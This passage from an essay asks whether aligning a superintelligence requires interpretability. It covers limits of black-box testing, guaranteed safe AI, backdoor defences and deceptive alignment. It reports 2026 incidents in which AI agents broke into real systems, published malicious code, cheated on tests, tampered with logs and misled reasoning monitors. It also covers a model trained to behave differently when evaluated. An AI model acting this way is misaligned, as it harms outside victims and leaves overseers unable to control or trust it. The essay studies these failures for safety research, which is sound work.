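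All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that future situations come from the same mix as the tested ones. A million variations on one question may all succeed or fail together, and would then provide much less evidence than a million independent tests. Changing situations are a bigger problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. That is good evidence about the next million miles only if driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should assume that situations will change, because powerful AI will help create new ones. For example, a superintelligence that transformed medicine would soon be giving advice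 in conditions where nobody had tested it.

Rare situations are a problem for testing even if the conditions a system faces never change. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testers who see only inputs and outputs cannot estimate a system's risk accurately if the situations that matter almost never come up in their tests. If such a situation comes up in one test in ten million, a million tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not overcome this limit. Probing the system's internals can overcome it, but only to the extent that people understand what they find.

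*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a similar result for rare harms. If the harm rate is low enough, a test of any feasible size that finds no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. If the model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation, that strategy further limits how much all the tests together can reveal. An aligned system would have no reason to behave deceptively, but its perfect score would look the same as a deceptive system's.

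### Whether reliability is enough

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a process that nobody can follow, provided the process is reliable. Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, adapts an older one by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gave the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Similarly, researchers may believe the results of a computer simulation if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Goldman requires only that the process be reliable, but Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking it is. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies the theory to algorithms more generally, as an alternative to justifying their outputs by exposing their internal workings.

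Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, and most of them would be weak for an opaque superintelligence. Researchers can verify that a program solves its equations correctly, but there are no equations for good advice. They can validate results against measurements, but only when the results can be measured. They can also check whether many different models give the same answer, but several superintelligences might agree because similar training gave them the same flaw. Expert knowledge is a rather weak source even for simulations, and would be weaker still for a system far more capable than the experts.

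The only remaining source of reliability is a history of success, and under the theory, it justifies expecting continued reliability only in similar situations. Durán and Formanek add that each source of reliability must itself be reliable, and admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a single grave error can destroy the case for a system's reliability, even if it barely changes the statistics. A face-recognition program might have an excellent record of identifying suspects and then pick out an innocent person. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies that people should run the program again under similar conditions. An error that does not recur may have been bad luck, but one that does is systematic, and people then need to find out which of their reasons for trusting the program was inadequate, incorrect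 or missing.

But the ministry cannot rerun an epidemic. Durán accepts that repetition is not always possible, and in such cases recommends tracing the failure to the missing check. That takes some understanding of how the system works, which the theory was meant to make unnecessary. Alvarado (2024) raises a related problem in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, which is that features inside a computational system may be essential to its reliability.

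Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, find it plausible that trusting an opaque system is sometimes justified, but think the theory neglects the person who uses it. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable beliefs in another. They also object that the theory does not specify how much reliability is enough, and argue that the threshold should depend on the moral stakes. With a superintelligence the stakes could be extremely high, so the required failure rate might be too low for any feasible number of tests to establish.

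### Proof without understanding

AI systems now write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A Lean proof states every definition and step precisely enough for a small program to confirm that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Mathematicians can therefore be sure of the result without following the proof or relying on the track record of whoever or whatever wrote it.

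Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to understand only the checker and the theorem, which they have to read to make sure it states what they wanted to know.

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar assurance for AI systems, and call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
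- A *safety specification* states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The guarantee would hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", which is what the ministry needs. The approach looks promising for narrow purposes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI systems that translate software between programming languages and prove that the new version does the same as the old.

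The verifier would need a formal statement of alignment to check, and nobody has one. Even the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is very hard to formalise. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the world model would need to be extremely detailed. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but to verify this they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which would make it less opaque. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

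Developers might substitute something measurable, such as hospital admissions. But a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so when a powerful system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). The system might reduce admissions by making hospitals hard to reach. If developers try to learn the specification from human behaviour, they face the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, and they usually end up with another model that people cannot interpret. The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications covers everything humans might want in every context. Conitzer's ants suggest that nobody could write such a specification, because it would have to cover options that nobody has imagined.

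The world model may also be wrong. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance that the system will behave acceptably in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like people to understand the world model, but doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a range of things that people might do and proving that the system is safe whatever people do within that range. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

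With this approach, people have to understand the specification and the world model instead of the system itself. That would be a gain if these were much simpler than the system. They probably are for a DNA synthesiser, but they may not be for general advice on how to run a country's health service.

### Repair without detection

People can sometimes remove a fault without finding out whether it is there. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for some *backdoors*, which are hidden flaws that let an attacker control a model's output on chosen inputs. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model to spot fraudulent returns. The model is 90 per cent accurate, but its maker has secretly made it pass any fraudulent return with the address written in a particular way. Goldwasser and others had already proved that in some cases nobody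 can detect such a backdoor without breaking standard encryption. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their remedy to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose its results wrap round at 100, so that 88 + 84 gives 72. Someone who wants to add 27 and 45 picks a random number, say 61, and makes three requests:

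- 27 + 61, which gives 88
- 45 − 61, which gives −16, or 84 after wrapping round
- 88 + 84, which gives 72

The two 61s cancel, so the result is 27 + 45. This is correct unless the program gets one of the three requests wrong, which happens at most about 45 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, a mistake becomes very unlikely. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong, and an attacker who had sabotaged 27 + 45 would gain nothing, because the user never asks the program for that sum.

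Rephrasing the question slightly would be a weaker defence. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that an attacker can corrupt a model's answers to every input close to a chosen one, so their own methods use inputs from across the whole range.

This kind of repair requires a question that can be split into random questions whose answers can be combined to answer the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works, assuming the true answers come close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The model must also be accurate on average, which the user can check against a sample of correct answers.

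The ministry could meet neither condition. Nobody knows how to split "How should we prevent the next epidemic?" into random questions in this way, or has a list of correct answers to questions that only a superintelligence can answer. A misaligned system might also go wrong on far more than a few sabotaged inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the idea could work for real models.

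### What the ministry would still lack

Even if the ministry somehow obtained good grounds for believing that its system was aligned, it would struggle to distinguish the system's errors from its better judgement. The system might advise ending a vaccination programme that every expert supports, either because it had noticed something they missed or because it had made a mistake despite its good intentions. If the experts could follow its reasoning, they could look for a false premise, just as people could see why the pneumonia model that Lipton discusses underrated the danger to patients with asthma. Otherwise the ministry can either always defer to the system and act on its mistakes, or overrule it whenever its advice looks strange and lose much of the benefit of having a superintelligence.

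After a failure, the ministry would not know what to repair. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning goes wrong, people cannot tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a change in the environment.

The ministry would also be slow to notice drift in the system or the world around it. Durán gives the example of a reliable face-recognition algorithm used on people wearing surgical masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone who knew that the algorithm relied on the shape of the mouth could predict the problem, without having to wait for errors to lower its success rate. If a system's failure rate rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, it would still make about 100,000 decisions, on average, before its first failure. This delay might be tolerable if the errors were minor, but the first failure could be a catastrophe.

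Finally, the ministry could not safely trust the system's successor just because it trusted the system. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 began to break up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that had worked on Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. A value for the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it.

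A successor to the ministry's system would have different weights, and might have different concepts and plans, so its test record would start from zero. If people knew what made the old system trustworthy, they could check whether the new one had it too. The ministry could ask the old system to vouch for the new one. Conitzer considers a similar arrangement, in which AI that is not yet superintelligent helps people align a superintelligence, and expects that the helper would probably understand as little as they do.

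## What a misaligned but interpretable superintelligence would be like

Suppose the health ministry replaces its opaque system with one whose objective anybody can read. The new system's program lists possible plans, forecasts how many early deaths the ministry's database will record under each, and carries out the plan with the lowest number. The ministry wants fewer people to die, whereas the system is built to reduce recorded deaths. Two of its plans might look like this:

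| Plan | Early deaths | Early deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate widely before the winter | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Stop the database from recording deaths | 60,000 | 0 |

The system chooses the second plan, and an official who reads the program can work this out in advance.

Reading the objective doesn't change it. The program uses the official's disapproval, like any other fact about the world, only to make its forecasts. If the official would notice the missing records and restore them, the forecast for the second plan rises to 60,000, and the system looks for a version that nobody will notice. Explaining what the ministry really wanted would not help, because the system may already know that.

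In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a general reason to expect this. False beliefs lead a system to make wrong predictions, which training can correct, but a wrong goal need not produce any such errors. He also argues that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, so the system would not come to share the ministry's aims just by becoming more capable.

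The official knows what the system is trying to do, but may not be able to foresee how it will do it. Similarly, someone playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win, but not the grandmaster's next move. Still, the official has a good reason not to switch the system on, and might not have had one if the objective had been hidden.

### Small agents with the wrong goal

A neural network's weights contain no line of text stating its goal, so researchers have to search for it. Some early attempts used agents that play simple video games such as CoinRun, in which a character has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the end of each level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues found features inside a CoinRun agent that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check this, they edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. It then failed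 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting one, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed.

The agent seemed to value the coin. When it mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, its estimate of its chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent. But when other researchers later put the coin in random places, the same agent usually ran past it to the far end of the level. The coin had always been at the end during training, so running to the end had earned the same reward as seeking the coin. Hilton and colleagues had correctly identified objects the agent could detect, but that was not enough to reveal its goal.

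Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent already known to have this kind of fault. Its developers had trained it to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict which it would do. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

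They also found 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese, which was the intended goal. By changing just one activation out of 32,768, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all 11 groups, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they had not found. Even in such a small, simple environment, they could only partly read and redirect the agent's goals.

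### Four break-ins in 2026

A more serious example involves far more capable systems, whose written reasoning is in ordinary English. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their instructions also set no limits on where they could look.

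Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public repository for Python software, because it expected its target to install the code from there. It needed an email address to register, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it could use to get the address. It eventually published the code, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

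Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It noted the site was real, assumed the exercise included it, and downloaded and altered user data. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to quit did not work, so it kept looking and broke into someone else's machine.

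The models wrote much of this openly in their reasoning. When PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups hindered it, Mythos 5 wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that uploading the code to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, and then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, and no goal beyond completing the exercise. It concluded that the models were misaligned because they were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

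Mythos 5's reasoning was a better guide to what it was doing than to why. Anthropic showed the outputs that the model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic stated unambiguously in the added text that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative.

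Anthropic had been more confident in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which said that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. These systems were therefore only partly interpretable. The transcripts showed the break-ins and the models' arguments for them, but Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the models had believed.

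### Reading in time

An interpretable system protects people only if someone reads it in time and acts on what they find. The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Anthropic found the three others, the earliest from April, on 24 July, a day after it began a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had finished.

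Someone reading along during either run would have had plenty of time to stop it before it did any harm. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions and published the malicious code after about 1,400. The Opus 4.6 version tried to give up eight times.

But people cannot watch everything. When Anthropic later extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, one person reading a transcript a minute without a break would have taken more than 900 years. Anthropic instead scanned them automatically for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. People would probably need another AI system to monitor a superintelligence too, and they would then need grounds for trusting that system.

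A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor did better when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, actions and results, flagging about half of the actions.

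On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a security test. Some of the agents it was testing were acting against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later found that agents had acted this way in 10 of 122 runs. It detected the agents through their network traffic, which people can monitor even when a system's reasoning is opaque.

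Since the break-ins, Anthropic has added a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor like this would make a superintelligence's readability useful, provided the monitor could keep up. If the system went from plan to attack in a few seconds, a person would have no time to read its reasoning.

### Why knowing is not fixing

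Yudkowsky argues that even a prompt and accurate warning would not be enough. Suppose researchers can read a moderately capable system and discover that it is planning to kill everyone. They can refuse to run it, but they still don't know how to build a more powerful system that has no such plan, and a less careful developer may build a dangerous one a couple of years later. In Yudkowsky's view, the discovery would achieve only "dying with more dignity".

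Yudkowsky argues that training the system until the detector stops finding bad plans would partly reward better plans and partly reward bad plans that are harder to detect. He also expects some problems to appear only once a system can defeat the people running it. A remedy that worked on a weaker system might then fail on a stronger one, and those people might be unable to try another.

This is right about what a warning contains. In the ministry's case, the official can see from the program that its objective is wrong, but not what a good objective would be. How much this matters depends on what people do with the warning.

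A warning can stop a deployment or interrupt training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version. A readable symptom and a good guess about the cause were enough for it to act without a complete theory of alignment. Still, the fault was mild and the model was far from superintelligent. The remedy also did not prevent the more serious behaviour of Mythos 5 later that year.

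Stopping one developer does little if the others carry on. Yudkowsky argues that even if every powerful developer held back, this would only give people more time, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. That time could still be valuable, because he accepts that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Clear interpretability evidence that a system is dangerous would be more useful if it persuaded governments and rival developers to slow down too.

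### Surviving a misaligned superintelligence

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak argues that one misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily mean the end of humanity, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world if it had existed in its present form 200 years ago. Today it is a poor and isolated state, because other countries have modern weapons too.

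Barak applies this to AI by treating computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Some of it would go to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. If defenders had much more than attackers, they could find dangerous technologies first and prepare for them. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately difficult: killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Barak accepts that intelligence may help attackers more than defenders, in which case defenders would need a larger lead, but doubts that there is a level of intelligence at which a single misaligned system guarantees disaster.

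Barak says that a hostile superintelligence with no rivals would destroy us. The argument therefore holds only if other superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones are dominant. Interpretability could help meet this condition, because defenders who could read the systems around them would know which to trust and which to contain.

Yudkowsky expects a world of many superintelligences to go badly. In his example, 20 superintelligences with different goals might cooperate and leave humanity out, because they could reason about each other's code and humans could not. They would be interpretable to one another but not to us, which would help them act together against us. He assumes that none of the 20 is on humanity's side, whereas Barak assumes that most of the available power is. They disagree largely about whether people can build enough aligned systems before a misaligned one becomes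 dominant, and being able to interpret the misaligned one would not settle that.

### Whether anyone would believe the evidence

Even if specialists could read a misaligned superintelligence, they would still have to convince the people with the power to stop it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a system's internals alone would probably not be enough. Suppose researchers have a well-tested method for making part of a system answer questions honestly, and the answers indicate that a proposed action will have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But nobody can see how the action would cause harm, even after hearing an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that company leaders or officials would take drastic and expensive steps on that basis, and thinks strong evidence has to rest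 at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

The official could show a minister the line in the ministry's simple program that counts recorded deaths. For a neural network, the evidence might be that certain activations resemble those that usually accompany deception. A few specialists could then interpret the network, but the people who had to make the decision could not.

In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions to examine 234 actions in which the model had called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the descriptions suggested that the model was registering the environment as real. Anthropic called this internal evidence only weakly suggestive, partly because the tool's descriptions can be made up, and said that it trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more. If a company's own researchers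 treat such evidence so cautiously, a government is unlikely to shut down a valuable system because of it.

Behavioural evidence is more persuasive, but people can explain that away too. In July, Anthropic already knew that its models had broken into real companies, yet it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind after a longer investigation. But it had acted before it had an explanation, halting its security evaluations on the first day of its search, when it had found only signs that models might have reached the internet.

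Redwood Research still sees uses for internal evidence. Researchers could use it to find a situation in which the system does something visibly terrible, although a hard enough search might make any system look bad. It could help show whether an act of sabotage was deliberate. Staff who found it convincing could take more precautions, even if their managers did not. Developers could also agree in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, on a specific response if a detector went off. This would address the problem most directly, because nobody would have to persuade others to act during a crisis.

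### Whether the system would stay readable

A misaligned system pursuing a goal would have a reason to become unreadable. If the ministry's system predicted that officials would read its plans and block them, it would score better by hiding the plans. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI system with its own goals to show no sign of misalignment until it is nearly certain to win.

To hide effectively, the system would have to know that people were reading it, which parts they were reading and what would alarm them. It would also have to expect them to correct it if they understood it, and have some way to interfere with what they saw. It could mislead people who read its written reasoning by leaving out the important steps, but only if it could still do the work without writing them down. Misleading people who read its activations would be harder, because the system would have to control its own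 internal computation, influence its training, alter its weights or tamper with the tools used to read them.

The system would also have to work out how to hide its thinking while people could still read it. If they could see every plan, they would see the plan to hide and could stop the system before it succeeded. The system could therefore stay misaligned but interpretable for as long as its readers missed nothing important and acted at the first sign of such a plan, though a single unmonitored place to think might be enough for it to escape their view.

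Some misaligned systems would have no reason to hide their plans. A system that cared only about finishing its current task might be indifferent to what people did to it afterwards. A system so powerful that nobody could stop it would also gain nothing from secrecy, so people might be able to read its plans but be unable to prevent it from carrying them out.

Current models show only hints of such behaviour. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went further. Two members of METR, an evaluation organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt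 (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some tried to tamper with logs so that the scoring system would accept their cheating. Yet the agents' messages and transcripts were readable enough for the investigators to reconstruct what they had done.

Developers can also make a system less readable by accident, since training on a model's written reasoning can encourage concealment. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training, but found in spring 2026 that configuration errors had caused it in a fraction of its runs. A misaligned model could therefore become harder to read without planning to hide.

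## The view that alignment requires interpretability

Some researchers conclude that alignment requires interpretability, because a deceptive system could pass every behavioural test. They think people will have to see inside very powerful AI systems before they can safely rely on them.

### A brain scan for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei proposes examining AI models much as a doctor examines a patient with an MRI scanner. The doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug, then scans again to see whether the drug is working. A developer would scan a model for signs of deceit, power-seeking and other faults, change its training, then scan it again.

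Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. He would bet strongly on researchers being able to scan models reliably within five to ten years. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

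Its interpretability team has since stopped aiming mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still want to see inside models, but tools for catching particular problems would fall well short of the scan that Amodei described.

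Sengupta and colleagues want developers to design models to be easier to inspect. Such a model would have separable parts that each handle few concepts, and would keep records that let an auditor trace a decision to the parts that produced it. They argue that training on human feedback improves a model's outputs but may leave deceptive reasoning intact, and that without interpretability, alignment becomes "a matter of hope". But they describe interpretability as a complement to behavioural methods, not a replacement. They also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model's workings that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

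The idea goes back at least to 2019, when the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up his conversations with Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah compared interpretability to a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. Developers could inspect a system before deploying it, throw it away if it had learned the wrong thing, and try again. This works as long as the system isn't actively trying to make the tools give misleading results.

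By 2022 Hubinger thought transparency was the condition for success that would be hardest to replace and least likely to be met by default. Developers who can't see how training changes a model's internals have to get those internals right on the first try, and he doubted that humanity gets much right on the first try. He also distinguished between asking what a given part of a model does and asking whether any part of it does a certain thing. Finding deception requires answering the second question, which is much harder, because researchers could correctly explain most of a model and still miss deception in the rest.

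Hubinger also pointed out that the tools might work only on models that are not trying to evade them. People would then need to know that a model was not trying to evade the tools before they could trust them, but that is what they wanted the tools to find out. He proposed looking during training for something that deception depends on, such as long-term goals, and preventing it from developing.

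### The argument from identical behaviour

The central argument for the view has five steps:

1. A deceptively aligned system behaves well whenever it thinks people may be testing it.
2. If it can recognise the tests, it passes every test that an aligned system would pass.
3. The results are then the same for both systems, so they are no evidence about which one people have.
4. The two systems would act differently in real use, so something inside them must differ.
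5. Only an examination of their internals can therefore tell them apart before the deceptive one does harm.

Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might be informative but is obviously unreliable.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the first three steps into a theorem. It assumes that testers see a system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that systems can respond to clues about whether they are in a test, and that two possible systems act identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can then determine which of the two the testers have. The proof is short because the assumptions already imply that both systems give every response in the tests with the same probability, which makes every possible set of results equally likely from either.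 The problem doesn't require scheming, since a system that had merely come to depend on some peculiarity of the tests would also cause it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in tests, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids the lava regardless. The other takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky short cut to save steps. Over 100,000 runs in test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In real-use conditions, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent. Anybody who could read the second agent's rule would have seen the problem without running the agent.

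A real language model can learn to do the same. Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions indicated an evaluation and "comply" when they indicated deployment. It did so every time on new questions. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the intended answer only 15.9 per cent of the time, and usually gave neither answer. It answered "comply" to only one of 1,440 reworded deployment instructions. This model had learned to respond to particular words, but a superintelligence would presumably recognise a test however the testers phrased it.

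The fifth step goes further than the theorem does. Testers have another option, which is to make their tests indistinguishable from real use. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how differently a system can behave in the two settings, assuming it is equally likely to be in either:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information about the setting)

The difference is the largest gap between the system's probability of acting in some way during a test and its probability of doing so in real use. The information, measured in nats, is how much the system's observations reveal about which setting it is in. With no information, the system cannot behave differently in the two settings, but with just 3 per cent of the information needed to be certain, the formula allows a gap of about 20 percentage points.

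AI models can often recognise current tests as tests. When Anthropic translated Claude's activations into written descriptions, these suggested that in 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the model believed it was being evaluated, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations. Developers could use such descriptions to make their tests more convincing. But it would be much harder to fake a convincing opportunity to take over a country, and a deceptive superintelligence might not reveal itself until it had an opportunity of that kind.

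The fourth step shows that something inside the two systems must differ, but it does not show that people can find the difference or recognise what it means. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a particular internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial habit.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose developers have 1,000 systems, of which 100 are deceptive and 900 are aligned. Every aligned system passes the behavioural tests, and so do 95 per cent of the deceptive ones. Of the 995 systems that pass, 95 are deceptive, so the chance that a system is deceptive falls only from 10 to 9.5 per cent once it has passed.

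The developers then examine the internals of the 995 systems. Their check clears 95 per cent of the aligned systems (855) and 20 per cent of the deceptive ones (19). The chance that a cleared system is deceptive is 19 in 874, or about 2.2 per cent.

| Stage | Aligned systems left | Deceptive systems left | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After the tests | 900 | 95 | 9.5% |
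| After an independent internal check | 855 | 19 | 2.2% |
| After a check that the same systems fool | 855 | 95 | 10% |

Passing the internal check is stronger evidence of alignment than passing the tests, because deceptive systems pass the check much less often than aligned ones do. About 30 more behavioural tests like the first would have provided as much evidence if deceptive systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each one. The chances probably would not be independent, since a system that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

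The same problem can affect the internal check. The figure of 20 per cent has to hold for the deceptive systems that passed the tests, and these may be the most skilful deceivers. A system that can work out what testers want to see might also be able to keep signs of deception out of its activations. If the check clears 60 per cent of these deceptive systems, the final chance of deception is about 6.3 per cent. If it clears all of them, the chance is 10 per cent again, as the last row shows. The developers would then probably feel safer, even though they had discarded 45 aligned systems without reducing the chance of deception.

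Nobody knows what the true figure would be. Researchers can measure how often a check finds faults that colleagues have planted in a model, as in an exercise Amodei describes, but they have no naturally deceptive superintelligences to test it on.

Amodei wants to keep the check independent by treating it like an exam paper that students must not see in advance. He shares Yudkowsky's worry about training a model to satisfy the check, and adds that developers should avoid consulting it too often while they adjust the training. Suppose developers make small changes to every system that fails and check it again, up to five checks in all. If a deceptive system keeps its goals through these changes but has a new 20 per cent chance of passing each check, about 67 per cent of deceptive systems would eventually pass, and the final chance of deception would be 6.6 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent.

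The starting figure matters as well, and experts disagree about it enormously. Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deception is the default outcome. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts it below 1 per cent for transformative AI. With the same tests and the same independent check, the results would be:

| Chance of deception at the start | After the tests | After the internal check |
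|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 79% | 44% |

Someone who starts out thinking a system is 80 per cent likely to be deceptive would still put the chance near 50 per cent after a rather good scan found nothing, and would need a far better scan. Someone who starts at 1 per cent may doubt that the scan is worth the trouble, especially because most of its alarms would be false. Of every 1,000 systems, it would flag about 57, of which only about eight would be deceptive.

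In practice, developers combine more than two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It gives four grounds: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training its current models received, and its assessment of those models. Each ground supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, provided that one mistake would not undermine several at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and underestimating it could undermine several grounds at once.

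### Four claims in one

A fourth meaning of "alignment requires interpretability" is that nobody should deploy an opaque system. Refuting each of the four claims would take a different kind of counterexample.

| Interpretability is necessary for | What would refute this |
|---|---|
| A system to be aligned | An aligned system that nobody can interpret |
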